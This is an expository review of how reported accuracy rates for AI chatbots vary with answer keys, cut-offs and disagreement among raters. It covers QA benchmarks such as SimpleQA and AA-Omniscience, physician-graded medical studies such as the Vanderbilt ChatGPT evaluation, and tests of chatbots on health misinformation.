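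The effect of the filtering is harder to determine. Questions whose answers change over time should be difficult for a model without web access, so keeping them should have lowered Kamalloo and colleagues' figure. But their raters could accept an answer that had once been right, since the question gave no date. For the *iZombie* query, they would accept either of two dates in 2018.

The number of raters matters as well. Wang and colleagues' figure for this model depends on one person's verdicts. Kamalloo and colleagues' first two raters disagreed on more than one answer in eight, so either of them alone might have produced a rate a few points away from the final one. Small differences in the prompt could have changed the rate by a similar amount, since adding 64 sample questions raised it by 4.4 points.

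Any two or three of these would be enough to explain six points, and the published rates don't show which ones did. Both groups released their verdicts, which Wang and colleagues call the EVOUNA dataset in their case. Roughly 250 of the 301 questions should appear in both, so someone could compare the verdicts question by question.

Badshah and Sajjad had three graduate students grade answers from ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 model to 300 questions from each set, without knowing which model had written them. The students accepted 65.3% of the answers on Natural Questions and 93.0% on TriviaQA. Both differ from Wang and colleagues' main figures by about eight points, in opposite directions.

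Filtering could explain the difference on Natural Questions. Badshah and Sajjad did not filter their questions, and 65.3% falls within the 61% to 77% range that Wang and colleagues' filter allows. It is also close to the lower of their two human scores.

The TriviaQA figure is well outside the corresponding range of 82% to 85%, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The same lenient lexical-matching rule accepted similar shares of the answers in both studies (74.3% and 76.7%). That suggests the model's answers were about equally good and the students were more willing to accept answers worded differently from the key. They had been told to allow synonyms and different phrasing, whereas Wang and colleagues' raters counted even a spelling mistake as an error.

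Badshah and Sajjad also tested DeepSeek-V3, a much newer and stronger model, which scored 60.3% on Natural Questions, slightly below GPT-3.5. The difference could easily be chance, but a better model should have been clearly ahead. Once models can answer most of the questions, the answers still marked wrong are largely due to ambiguous queries and outdated or incorrect keys, which a better model can't do much about.

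### Tests without web search in 2025 and 2026

By late 2024, Wei and colleagues considered both sets saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the results to separate them. Newer tests of short factual questions therefore use only difficult ones. These tests are closed-book, so the model has to answer from memory, without web search or documents. Another language model usually grades the answers, so the results below are not human evaluations of the kind done in the 2023 studies.

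OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both scored below 50% on SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues released in November 2024. These rates are not comparable with the much higher ones from 2023, such as early ChatGPT's 73.0% on Natural Questions, because the tests use different questions. The gap therefore doesn't show that early ChatGPT was the better model.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) documented problems with SimpleQA. Of its 4,326 questions, 119 asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Some answer keys contradicted other sources, and some required more precision than the facts allow. The key for the number of UN volunteers in 2019 was 8,282, so a reply of 8,333 counted as wrong. The researchers cut the set to 1,000 questions, corrected keys where they could and gave many numerical answers an acceptable range.

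They also recorded how these changes affected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its score, which combines SimpleQA's two accuracy measures, rose from 54.0 to 58.4 after they dealt with the faulty answer keys. Those keys had therefore lowered the score by more than four points on a test that OpenAI had built with unusual care. Removing the easiest questions then brought the score down to 55.6.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of the questions in the finished set correctly, and GPT-5 answered 50.9%. Haas and colleagues all worked at Google, so this is not an independent evaluation, and Google's model came first. An OpenAI model graded the answers, which makes outright favouritism less likely.

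Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a more independent and more recent test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and they are meant to be answerable only by experts. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as only partially correct. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident. A Google model graded the answers because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives the researchers tried.

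In November 2025, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy on this test, at 39%. Artificial Analysis later reported 57% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, on 1 September 2026, 67.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These scores can be compared with one another, unlike scores from different tests.

The company's figures imply that Fable 5.1 also answered about 24% of the questions incorrectly. It declined to answer about 7%, and its remaining answers were partially correct. The questions are for specialists, so the error rate on ordinary questions should be much lower.

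A model's score may include answers from another model. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in June that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in a test of the earlier Claude Fable 5. The results for Fable 5.1 carry a similar "fallback" label.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its AA-Omniscience test, so scores on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, are not comparable with earlier ones. Most models score lower on the new version. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. It declined to answer far more often than Fable 5.1, and its published results work out to about 59% right and only 5% wrong.

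None of these tests measures how often an assistant correctly answers the questions people usually ask. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) comes closer in its choice of subjects. It includes a closed-book test whose questions reflect the interests of many users and have answers supported by Wikipedia. But this test, too, includes only questions that were difficult for models.

### The same kind of question with web search

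Web search makes a far larger difference now than it did for Bing Chat in 2023. The models that got about half of SimpleQA Verified right from memory did almost perfectly when Haas and colleagues let them use search and other tools. The researchers give no exact figure and conclude that the set is useful only for testing what a model remembers. For short questions with a single published answer, this result is therefore a better guide to today's assistants that use search than the scores from memory.

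This is still a favourable case for a searching assistant, which only had to find a page with the answer and read it correctly. Each SimpleQA question came with at least two web pages supporting the answer, and Haas and colleagues had removed the questions on which sources clearly disagreed. Bing Chat, which scored 79.9%, faced ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, problems that searching could not fix. But its test also left out the questions where search helps most, because Wang and colleagues had removed those whose answers change over time.

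## Physicians grading answers to their own medical questions

A doctor's questions about treatment usually don't come with an answer key, so only someone who knows the field can grade the replies. In early 2023, physicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee wrote questions about their own specialties and graded ChatGPT's answers. Johnson, Goodman and colleagues (2023) released the results in February as a preprint, a paper that no journal has yet reviewed, titled *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of AI-Generated Medical Responses*. Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues (2023) published the journal version, *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions*, in October.

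### How the physicians wrote their questions

The researchers invited 59 physicians, and 33 of them, from 17 specialties, took part. Each had to write six questions, three with a yes-or-no or right-or-wrong answer and three that called for a description or a list. Only the second kind are open factual questions, although ChatGPT answered both in free text. The physicians would have written 198 questions in total, but the researchers analysed 180 and did not explain the difference.

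The physicians labelled their own questions easy, medium or hard. One easy question was which treatments are first-line for stage IA mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma that appears in the skin. One hard question was whether a doctor can start one type of heart drug immediately after stopping another.

Some of the instructions made the test easier for ChatGPT. Every question had to have a clear, uncontroversial answer in medical guidelines, and that answer could not have changed since the beginning of 2021, because early ChatGPT had little information about later events. One investigator typed in all the questions, each in a new chat, and added "Be specific and incorporate any applicable medical guidelines", which few patients would think to add. Johnson and colleagues also pointed out that the physicians included details many patients could not supply, such as the stage of a cancer or the treatments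 already tried.

On the other hand, the researchers asked the physicians not to try their questions in ChatGPT first. This kept them from choosing questions they already knew it would get right or wrong.

Physicians are well placed to grade answers to their own questions because they know the subject and, like Surge's raters, know what they meant to ask. But each of the 180 questions had only one rater and no answer key, so the results don't show whether another specialist would have agreed. The physicians also knew they were grading a chatbot.

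### One set of scores, many accuracy rates

The physicians scored each answer from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (completely correct). The table shows the share of the 180 answers that count as accurate at each minimum score from 6 down to 2.

| Lowest score that counts as correct | Answers that pass | Accuracy rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (completely correct) | 71 | 39.4% |
| 5 (nearly all correct) | 104 | 57.8% |
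| 4 (more correct than incorrect) | 119 to 137 | 66% to 76% |
| 3 (about equally correct and incorrect) | 144 | 80.0% |
| 2 (more incorrect than correct) | 165 | 91.7% |

The row for 4 is an estimate because Goodman and colleagues don't report separate counts for scores of 3 and 4. The average score they report, 4.4, is consistent with between 15 and 33 scores of 4.

Depending on the cut-off, the same data therefore show that ChatGPT was right 39%, 57.8% or 80% of the time. The 80% is hard to defend because it counts half-wrong answers as correct. Johnson and colleagues reported the 57.8%, which the journal version rounds to "more than 50%". The sampling error on that figure is about 7 points either way, and probably more because each physician wrote several questions. Raising the cut-off from 5 to 6 lowers the rate by 18 points.

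Even a cut-off of 5 may be too low for medicine. The scale measures how much of an answer is wrong, not how serious the error is, so an answer with one dangerous mistake could count as "nearly all correct". Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that degrees of accuracy are an awkward measure in a field that requires strictly accurate information.

The published examples suggest what the scores meant. One physician asked which oral antibiotics can treat MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterial infection. ChatGPT's list included daptomycin and telavancin, which patients can't take by mouth, and left out trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, one of the most important options. The physician gave the answer a 3. Another question asked for the stage of a melanoma 1.2 mm deep, without ulceration or spread to the lymph nodes. ChatGPT answered IA instead of IB and scored 1.

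Answers that received the top score of 6 were not always flawless. One surgeon asked whether a patient needed radioactive iodine after an operation to remove a 2 cm thyroid tumour. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but added that guidelines recommend the treatment after such operations if the tumour is larger than 1 cm, which would include this patient. The surgeon gave the answer a 6.

Goodman and colleagues report medians in their abstract instead of using cut-offs. The median for the 180 answers was 5, which suggests that a typical answer was nearly all correct. However, the median would still have been 5 if all 76 answers that scored below 5 had been completely wrong. The average was lower, at 4.4, because in several cases the chatbot was, according to both versions of the paper, "spectacularly and surprisingly wrong".

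The physicians also graded completeness on a separate scale from 1 to 3. They called 53% of the answers comprehensive, 26% adequate and 12% incomplete. The remaining 8% were completely incorrect and got no completeness score, so the published average of 2.4 leaves out the worst answers. "Comprehensive" meant that the answer contained more than the physician had expected, which rewards long replies.

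An omission can do as much harm as a false statement. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a medical journal editorial, describes a test of four newer chatbots in which some replies left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage. It also reports that, according to OpenAI, more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week.

Scores differed surprisingly little by difficulty, averaging 4.6 for easy questions, 4.3 for medium ones and 4.2 for hard ones, and the gap could be due to chance. Either ChatGPT had gaps in its knowledge where a specialist would not expect them, or the physicians differed too much in how they judged difficulty for the labels to be useful. Descriptive questions averaged 4.3 and yes-or-no questions 4.5.

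### Three question sets behind one average

The abstracts of both versions cover 284 questions, which are the 180 plus 104 that the two senior authors, Douglas Johnson and Lee Wheless, wrote and graded themselves. Of those 104, 44 were about melanoma and immunotherapy (cancer treatment that works through the immune system) and 60 were about ten common conditions.

| | Questions | Average score out of 6 |
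|---|---|---|
| 17 specialties | 180 | 4.4 |
| Melanoma and immunotherapy | 44 | 5.2 |
| Common conditions | 60 | 5.7 |
| All | 284 | 4.8 |

The overall average of 4.8 depends on the sizes of the three question sets and does not describe any one of them. If the sets had been the same size, the same scores would have averaged 5.1. ChatGPT averaged about 5.5 on the two authors' questions and 4.4 on everyone else's.

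Johnson and colleagues suggest that the gap may have arisen because ChatGPT's training text contained more about common conditions, and because the model may have improved by the time they scored this set. The questions may also have been easier. One was whether patients who have had a heart attack should receive a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug), which few doctors would get wrong.

The raters may also explain the higher scores. The paper lists their field as dermatology or medical oncology, even for a question about heart disease, so they may have missed errors that a cardiologist would have caught. They may also have been more generous than their colleagues. Goodman and colleagues cite the higher scores of the two later sets as part of a "clear trend for improvement", but the questions and most of the raters changed along with the date, so the comparison can't show that the model got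 better.

Both authors graded these 104 answers, so they could measure how well their grades agreed. For accuracy on the melanoma questions, the preprint reports a kappa of 0.3 and the journal version reports 0.7. The journal version uses a weighted kappa, which probably explains the higher figure. Weighted kappa treats a 5 and a 6 as a near miss, while ordinary kappa treats them as the same disagreement as a 1 and a 6. The weighted version is reasonable for someone interested in average scores, but the difference between a 5 and a 6 matters to someone who counts only a 6 as correct.

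### Asking again after a bad answer

Of the 180 answers, 36 scored 1 or 2. The researchers asked ChatGPT 34 of those 36 questions again 8 to 17 days later, and the physicians graded the new answers. Scores rose for 26 questions, stayed the same for 7 and fell for 1. The average went from 1.6 to 3.9.

One question asked how long a patient should take two anti-clotting drugs together after a stroke caused by a narrowed artery in the brain. ChatGPT's answer on 9 January 2023 was at least a year, which scored 1. Its answer on 20 January was at least 90 days, with longer treatment for some patients, which scored 6. Both answers cited guidelines from the same American heart and stroke associations.

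Goodman and colleagues wrote that the chatbot "showed significant improvement over a short period of time" and suggested that continuous updates and user feedback could be the cause. Updates are a plausible cause, since OpenAI often changed the model. But the researchers re-asked only the questions with the worst answers, and scores on those were likely to rise even if the model had not changed.

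The reason is regression to the mean. When a score depends partly on luck, many of the lowest scores in a batch were unlucky, and these tend to be higher the next time even if nothing has changed. Suppose someone rolls 180 dice, sets aside those that show 1 or 2, and rolls 34 of them again. With the same mix of ones and twos as in the Vanderbilt data, about 25 dice will land higher than before, 6 the same and 3 lower, and their average will rise from 1.6 to 3.5. Of ChatGPT's 34 second answers, 26 scored higher than the first, 7 the same and 1 lower.

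Chance affected the Vanderbilt scores in at least two ways. ChatGPT could give different answers to the same question, as Xu and colleagues saw when they repeated a fact-checking prompt. A physician might also give the same answer a 2 on one day and a 3 on another.

Still, some questions were presumably harder for ChatGPT than others, so a bad first answer should make a bad second answer more likely. If the first scores had been unrelated to the second, the second answers should have averaged about 4.4, like the full set. They averaged 3.9, so the scores rose most of the way to that average. Regression to the mean can therefore explain the whole rise only if the first and second scores were very weakly related. That is possible, but it would mean ChatGPT was very erratic, and an update may well have contributed. The physicians would also have recognised their own questions and known that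 this was a second attempt, which could have made them more lenient.

The researchers did not repeat the questions behind the 71 answers with a perfect score. Asking all 180 questions again would have largely settled whether ChatGPT had really improved. If it had, the average for the whole set should have risen, but if only luck was involved, the average should have stayed about the same, because some of the 71 perfect answers would have got worse.

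The result is less encouraging for users than it looks, because at least 8 of the 34 second answers still scored 1 or 2. Users copying the method would also have to know which answers were bad before asking again.

### The same questions for GPT-4

The researchers' other comparison is better designed. About 90 days after the first answers, they asked GPT-4 all 44 melanoma and immunotherapy questions, whatever score the first answer had received. The same two authors graded the new answers, and the average score rose from 5.2 to 5.7. Regression to the mean can't explain this rise, because answers that had first scored well could also get worse.

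Goodman and colleagues also report that of 31 original scores below 6, 24 rose and 6 fell with GPT-4's answers. This comparison has the same flaw as the earlier re-asking, because it leaves out the perfect scores, which could have fallen but not risen. The average over all 44 questions is more reliable.

The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is limited because the two graders had written the questions and presumably knew that the new answers came from a stronger model. The questions also covered a small part of medicine, and GPT-3.5 already did well on them, so there wasn't much room to improve. The researchers did not test GPT-4 on the 180 questions from the other specialties, where early ChatGPT had done worse.

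### Questions designed to strain chatbots

Newspapers later reported a much worse result. Houston (2026) wrote in The Irish Times article *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic". The figure comes from *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Tiller and colleagues, 2026), published in BMJ Open in April.

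Researchers asked each chatbot 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment or to harm if followed without professional guidance. The raters also looked for false balance, where a chatbot presents a well-supported claim and an unsupported one as if they deserved equal weight. An answer could therefore be problematic without containing a false statement.

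Of the 250 answers, the raters found 126 unproblematic, 75 somewhat problematic and 49 highly problematic. The pass rate depends on the cut-off as much as it did at Vanderbilt. It is 50% if only the unproblematic answers pass, and 80% if the somewhat problematic ones pass too. Houston's summary reported the highly problematic fifth, while *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, counted both problematic groups as poor. Cha, in *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, wrote that one in five of the wrong answers were dangerous, but the highly problematic answers were a fifth of all answers and about two fifths of the problematic ones.

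The study's results are also older than its publication date suggests, because Tiller and colleagues asked the questions in February 2025. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the models as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 (for Meta AI) and Grok 2. If the ChatGPT label is right, that model dates from November 2022 and is of the same generation that the Vanderbilt physicians tested.

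The choice of questions probably had a larger effect. Tiller and colleagues wanted to strain the chatbots and push them towards misinformation or bad advice. One question asked how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, which assumes that it has some. Others were more neutral ("Does 5G cause cancer?"), and at least one, whether women will ever beat men in an elite marathon, has no established answer. Questions like the one about raw milk are useful for testing how easily a chatbot goes along with a false assumption, but less useful for estimating how often it answers ordinary questions correctly.

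Chatbots did especially badly on questions that called for a list. They gave 40 highly problematic answers to open-ended questions and only 9 to closed ones, according to Ticong (2026), in *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*. A chatbot asked "Which supplements are best for overall health?" may name half a dozen products, and each extra item is another chance to recommend something useless. The closed questions often had one correct answer.

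The five chatbots did not differ significantly overall, though Grok gave more highly problematic answers than expected by chance. BMJ Group gives Grok's share as 29 out of 50, but that can't be highly problematic answers alone, because the test statistic in Tiller and colleagues' abstract fits a count of about 15. The 29 probably includes the somewhat problematic answers. With five chatbots, it would not be very unusual for one to stand out this much by luck.

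Only Meta AI refused to answer any questions, one about anabolic steroids and one about alternatives to chemotherapy, and Tiller told Cha that both refusals were reasonable. BMJ Group says the answers carried few caveats, but Ticong reports that 179 of the 250 answers recommended consulting an expert. Both can be true only if the chatbots sounded sure of the facts and added a line about seeing a doctor. None of the chatbots could produce a fully accurate list of scientific references.

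Tiller and colleagues accept that their approach may have overstated the problem, since most people don't try to trip up a chatbot. ScienceAlert agrees that neutral wording would probably produce fewer errors, but argues that the conditions resemble real use because most people don't word health questions carefully. This argument has some merit, since a person who already believes in raw milk may well ask how much to drink. But careless wording differs from wording chosen to stress-test a model, and neither Tiller's team nor ScienceAlert has counted how often real users ask leading questions.

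ChatGPT did well in two 2023 tests that used easier questions about misinformation. *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions* used 13 questions from a US National Cancer Institute web page. Experts who did not know which answers were ChatGPT's judged 96.9% of them accurate, compared with 100% of the institute's own. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Health* reports 85.4% accuracy for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers to 11 vaccination myths listed by the World Health Organization.

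These figures probably overstate the chatbots' accuracy. Both organisations had published the correct answers online, so the models could have been trained on them. The questions were also about cancer and vaccines, the two subjects on which chatbots did best in Tiller and colleagues' test. Chatbots did worst there on nutrition and athletic performance, which have fewer official web pages that answer popular myths one by one.

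Missing information causes a different kind of error. Cha also reported on a 2025 test of 21 models on 29 medical cases. The models were wrong 80% of the time when they had to suggest possible diagnoses from limited information, but did well later in the cases, when they had more. The Vanderbilt physicians put the relevant details into their questions, so their test was closer to the later stages of these cases than to the early stage, which is more like a patient typing in a symptom.

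### Newer chatbots on single conditions

Researchers have since tested newer chatbots, usually on a single condition or procedure. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers 11 replies from each of four chatbots about injuries to a band of cartilage and ligaments in the wrist. Eight of the 44 replies, four from Microsoft's Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, contained at least one inaccurate or misleading statement. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, made no such statements. No reply met the researchers' definition of potentially harmful advice.

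A perfect record on 11 questions is weak evidence, since by the Wilson method it is compatible with a true error rate as high as 26%. Perplexity, for example, came last in a larger test on heart failure, *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*. Two reviewers compared 432 answers in that test with the American treatment guideline and other clinical evidence, and agreed closely on which ones contained errors (kappa = 0.84).

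| | Answers with errors, out of 108 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 | 5.6% |
| ChatGPT | 8 | 7.4% |
| Copilot | 10 | 9.3% |
| Perplexity | 16 | 14.8% |

The differences among the four assistants are larger than chance would explain, but chance could explain the gap between DeepSeek and ChatGPT. If Perplexity's error rate on wrist injuries were also 14.8%, it would still have about a one in six chance of answering 11 questions without an error.

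These error rates are much lower than at Vanderbilt, where physicians rated 42% of early ChatGPT's answers below "nearly all correct." Better models surely explain some of the difference. But the questions may also have been easier, since heart failure is a common condition with a detailed guideline, and early ChatGPT had already averaged 5.7 out of 6 on common conditions.

Strict reviewers can also make a newer chatbot look far worse than early ChatGPT. In *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*, researchers graded 90 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about sedation for medical procedures. They looked for confabulations, which normally means invented claims, but they also counted generally accurate answers as having "minor" confabulations if they were simplified, incomplete or too sweeping. Only 4 answers had no confabulations, 84 had minor ones, 2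 had moderate ones and none had major ones. The accuracy rate is 4% if minor confabulations count as errors and 98% if they don't.

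## Experts disagreeing about the same answers

Most of the Vanderbilt answers had only one grader. *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2023) shows how far graders can differ. Six physicians graded the same 25 answers about radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation.

### Six physicians and 25 answers

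Three of the researchers wrote 25 open questions about topics such as choosing patients for treatment, planning the radiation and managing side effects, and put them to ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 Turbo. Six radiation oncologists from two Swiss hospitals graded every answer for correctness and for usefulness, each on a scale from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). The oncologists could look things up and were asked to go by generally accepted medical knowledge instead of personal opinion. Unlike the Vanderbilt physicians, they didn't know that a chatbot had written the answers.

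Six physicians each graded the same 25 answers for correctness. Of their 150 grades, 44 were very good, 42 good, 29 acceptable, 14 bad and 21 very bad, so 115 (77%) were acceptable or better. But only 12 of the 25 answers (48%) got a grade of acceptable or better from all six physicians, and only 4 (16%) got good or very good from all six.

| Rule | Passes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The most lenient physician accepts the answer | 25 of 25 | 100% |
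| Fewer than four of the six physicians reject it | 18 to 24 of 25 | 72% to 96% |
| A grade is acceptable or better, all grades pooled | 115 of 150 | 77% |
| A grade is good or better, all grades pooled | 86 of 150 | 57% |
| The strictest physician accepts the answer | 14 of 25 | 56% |
| All six physicians accept it | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| No physician comments on an error in it | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| All six rate it good or very good | 4 of 25 | 16% |
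| All six rate it very good | 1 of 25 | 4% |

The six physicians individually rejected 0, 4, 7, 8, 8 and 11 answers, judging them on usefulness as well as correctness. Any one of them working alone would therefore have reported a rate between 56% and 100%. The range in the second row follows from the totals. The 35 bad or very bad grades fell on 13 answers, so at most seven answers can have received four or more of them, and at least one did.

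The pooled 77% is the chance that a random physician from this group would accept a random answer. A majority rule stops one careless or eccentric rater from deciding the result. Unanimity makes sense where a single specialist's objection might point to a real danger, but the rate then depends on the size of the panel, because an extra rater can lower it but never raise it. If six physicians each independently accepted 77% of the answers, all six would accept only about 20%. In fact, all six accepted 48%, so they agreed much more than chance would predict. Dennstädt and colleagues use the 48% figure when they discuss how well ChatGPT handled the clinical questions.

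The researchers also gave ChatGPT 70 multiple-choice questions with four options each, which can be scored without a rater's judgment. It answered 40 correctly (57%), including 11 of the 14 physics questions and 22 of the 44 clinical ones. It declined to answer four questions, saying that its knowledge ended in September 2021, although the answers to all four were older than that. Leaving those four out raises the rate to 61%. Neither figure shows which rate for the open questions is right, because the multiple-choice test covered more basic knowledge.

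### Ten experts with different standards

For *Credible Without Credit* (2023), Peskoff and Stewart recruited ten experts from their personal networks, in fields from toxicology to ballroom dance. Each expert wrote five common and five niche questions about their field. Peskoff and Stewart put all 100 questions to ChatGPT and YouChat, You.com's search chatbot, and the experts graded the answers to their own questions. Six experts took part in January 2023 and four in May.

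The experts placed 111 of the 200 answers (55.5%) in the top two of five accuracy categories, 51 in the middle one, and 38 (19%) in the bottom two. Counting the middle answers as correct would raise the share of correct answers to 81%.

Niche questions scored only 0.16 points lower than common ones on average. Each expert graded both kinds, so the comparison doesn't depend on some experts being stricter than others. Difficulty made little difference at Vanderbilt either. Some of the common questions weren't easy, though. For example, the opera expert asked which version of Wagner's *Tannhäuser* is the best, a question with no correct answer.

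The same expert asked whether the soprano Maria Callas was American. ChatGPT answered "No", then said that she was born in New York City to Greek immigrants and later acquired Greek citizenship. The expert gave this 1 out of 5, the grade for a completely inaccurate answer. Another rater might have scored it higher because most of the details are right, including her birthplace. A rater who followed Wang and colleagues' rule and judged only the direct answer at the start would have to mark it wrong. YouChat answered "Yes" and gave the same birthplace but still got only a 2, so the expert evidently objected to more than the opening yes or no.

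ChatGPT gave a similar answer to a question about quantum computers, but the quantum expert graded it much more leniently. Asked whether such machines can exist in the physical world, ChatGPT first called them "a theoretical concept" and then described prototypes that people had already built. The expert gave this answer a 5 and YouChat's plain "Yes" a 4.

The experts also differed in how they scored answers that glossed over a controversy. The neuroscientist took off one point when YouChat missed a long-running dispute about a method for controlling neurons. The toxicologist gave a 3 to an answer that treated the use of dialysis for lithium poisoning as settled. The geoarchaeologist gave a 1 to an answer that took a stronger position than the evidence supports. These answers may have differed in other ways, but Peskoff and Stewart also concluded that the experts applied fairly different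 standards, and they urged caution in interpreting the averages. Each question had only one grader, so we can't tell from the data how much of the spread in scores came from the chatbots and how much from the experts.

### Acceptable answers and poor agreement

Raters can also approve every answer and still agree poorly. For *ChatGPT provides acceptable responses to patient questions regarding common shoulder pathology* (2024), Ghilzai, Fiedler and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 in October 2023 to name the five most common shoulder conditions, write the five most common patient questions about each, and answer them. Three shoulder surgeons graded the 25 answers on the Vanderbilt scales, from 1 to 6 for accuracy and from 1 to 3 for completeness. All 25 met the threshold for an acceptable answer, which was at least 5 for accuracy and 2 for completeness.

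That 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChatGPT chose the questions itself and the researchers applied the cut-off to the average of the three surgeons' scores. Two 6s and a 3 average 5, so an answer could pass even if one surgeon thought it was half wrong. One passing answer said that tears of the rotator cuff, a group of tendons in the shoulder, may heal on their own, but the researchers point out that these tears generally don't.

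The surgeons' agreement on accuracy had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of only 0.477, which Ghilzai and colleagues call subpar. An ICC estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. Judging by its confidence interval, 0.477 is probably the ICC for the average of all three surgeons' scores, and the ICC for one surgeon alone would be about 0.23.

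An ICC falls when all the answers score about the same, much as kappa falls when raters accept nearly everything. The average accuracy scores for the five conditions ranged only from 5.1 to 5.8, so the surgeons must have given mostly 5s and 6s. Even a one-point difference between raters is large compared with the differences between such answers. The surgeons may have disagreed very little about whether ChatGPT was right, but their scores are a poor guide to which of its answers were better.

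The radiation oncologists' intraclass correlation (ICC) for correctness was 0.892, partly because the 25 answers they graded ranged from excellent to terrible. This must be the reliability of the six physicians' average grade, since their individual grades varied too much for it to describe a single physician. The figure for one physician is roughly 0.58. An average of six grades can be quite stable even when one physician rejects no answers and another rejects 11.

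Experts in other specialties have also graded answers well but agreed poorly with one another. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence as a Search Tool for Patients*, five experts rated ChatGPT-4's answers about orthodontics positively overall, but their agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.104. In *Assessing the quality of ChatGPT's responses to questions related to radiofrequency ablation*, evaluators graded most answers about this treatment for varicose veins as accurate, but their agreement was also poor.

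### Why experts disagree

Some disagreements are about contested facts. The linguist in Peskoff and Stewart's test gave one of YouChat's answers a 2 and called it invalid, but added that some linguists would agree with it. One of those linguists would presumably have graded it higher.

However, contested facts may add little to disagreement between experts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether chatbot replies met written criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test. Most replies had two graders per criterion, and the graders split in 22.5% of cases. In a subset with extra labels, they split 13.4% of the time when the medical question was truly uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain, but 28.0% when the question was ambiguous or left out necessary context. Peskoff and Stewart's linguist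 gave a 5 to an answer that was "appropriately waffly", and perhaps physicians can likewise agree that a reply describes an uncertainty well, even if they can't resolve it.

Differences in strictness are easiest to see in *Assessing the accuracy and readability of ChatGPT 4.0's original and simplified responses*, where two reviewers graded 30 answers about a hip operation. One rated 24 of them excellent (80%) and the other 17 (56.7%). They disagreed on seven answers, and the second reviewer was harsher each time. The two seem to have ranked the answers similarly but set different standards for "excellent". If answers that needed only minimal clarification also pass, the rates become 100% and 97%.

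Raters also give different weight to omissions. In their comments, the radiation oncologists mentioned errors or inaccuracies 40 times and asked for more detail 41 times. At least one physician pointed out an error in 16 of the 25 answers, but only 13 answers got a bad grade for correctness from any of them. So all six physicians passed at least three answers in which one of them had pointed out an error. A physician who counted missing details as errors would have failed more answers.

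Finally, raters make mistakes. One question in the radiation oncology test asked for a conversion that doctors use to compare treatment schedules. It asked what total dose, given in standard doses of 2 gray (the unit of radiation dose), would have the same effect as 20 doses of 3 gray. With the tissue sensitivity stated in the question, the answer is 60 × (3 + 2) / (2 + 2), or 75 gray. ChatGPT used a wrong formula and got 240. Five physicians graded this very bad. The sixth, who rejected none of the 25 answers, must have graded it good or very good, because no answer in the test averaged less than 1.5.

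A rater may also grade the same answer differently on another day. *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* had two reviewers grade chatbot advice on nerve pain from the lower back. Kappa for each reviewer's repeated ratings ranged from 0.70 to 1.0, depending on the chatbot, and kappa between the two reviewers ranged from 0.54 to 0.85. Some apparent disagreement between experts is probably this kind of inconsistency.

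### What training and written criteria can change

Training graders and giving them written criteria should help most with disagreements about strictness and omissions, because researchers can decide in advance how strict to be and what an answer must contain. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) went further than most in *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*. In July 2026 they put 60 questions about diabetic nerve pain to five chatbots and listed six elements that a good answer to each question should include. Four doctors and a nurse practised on 25 trial answers, discussed their differences, and then independently graded the 300 real answers without being told which chatbot had written them.

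Their single-reviewer ICC for accuracy was 0.881, compared with about 0.58 for the radiation oncologists and 0.23 for the shoulder surgeons. The preparation probably explains much of the higher agreement, but the five chatbots also differed clearly in quality, which raises an ICC. The median accuracy score was 4.5 out of 5 for ChatGPT and 3 for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

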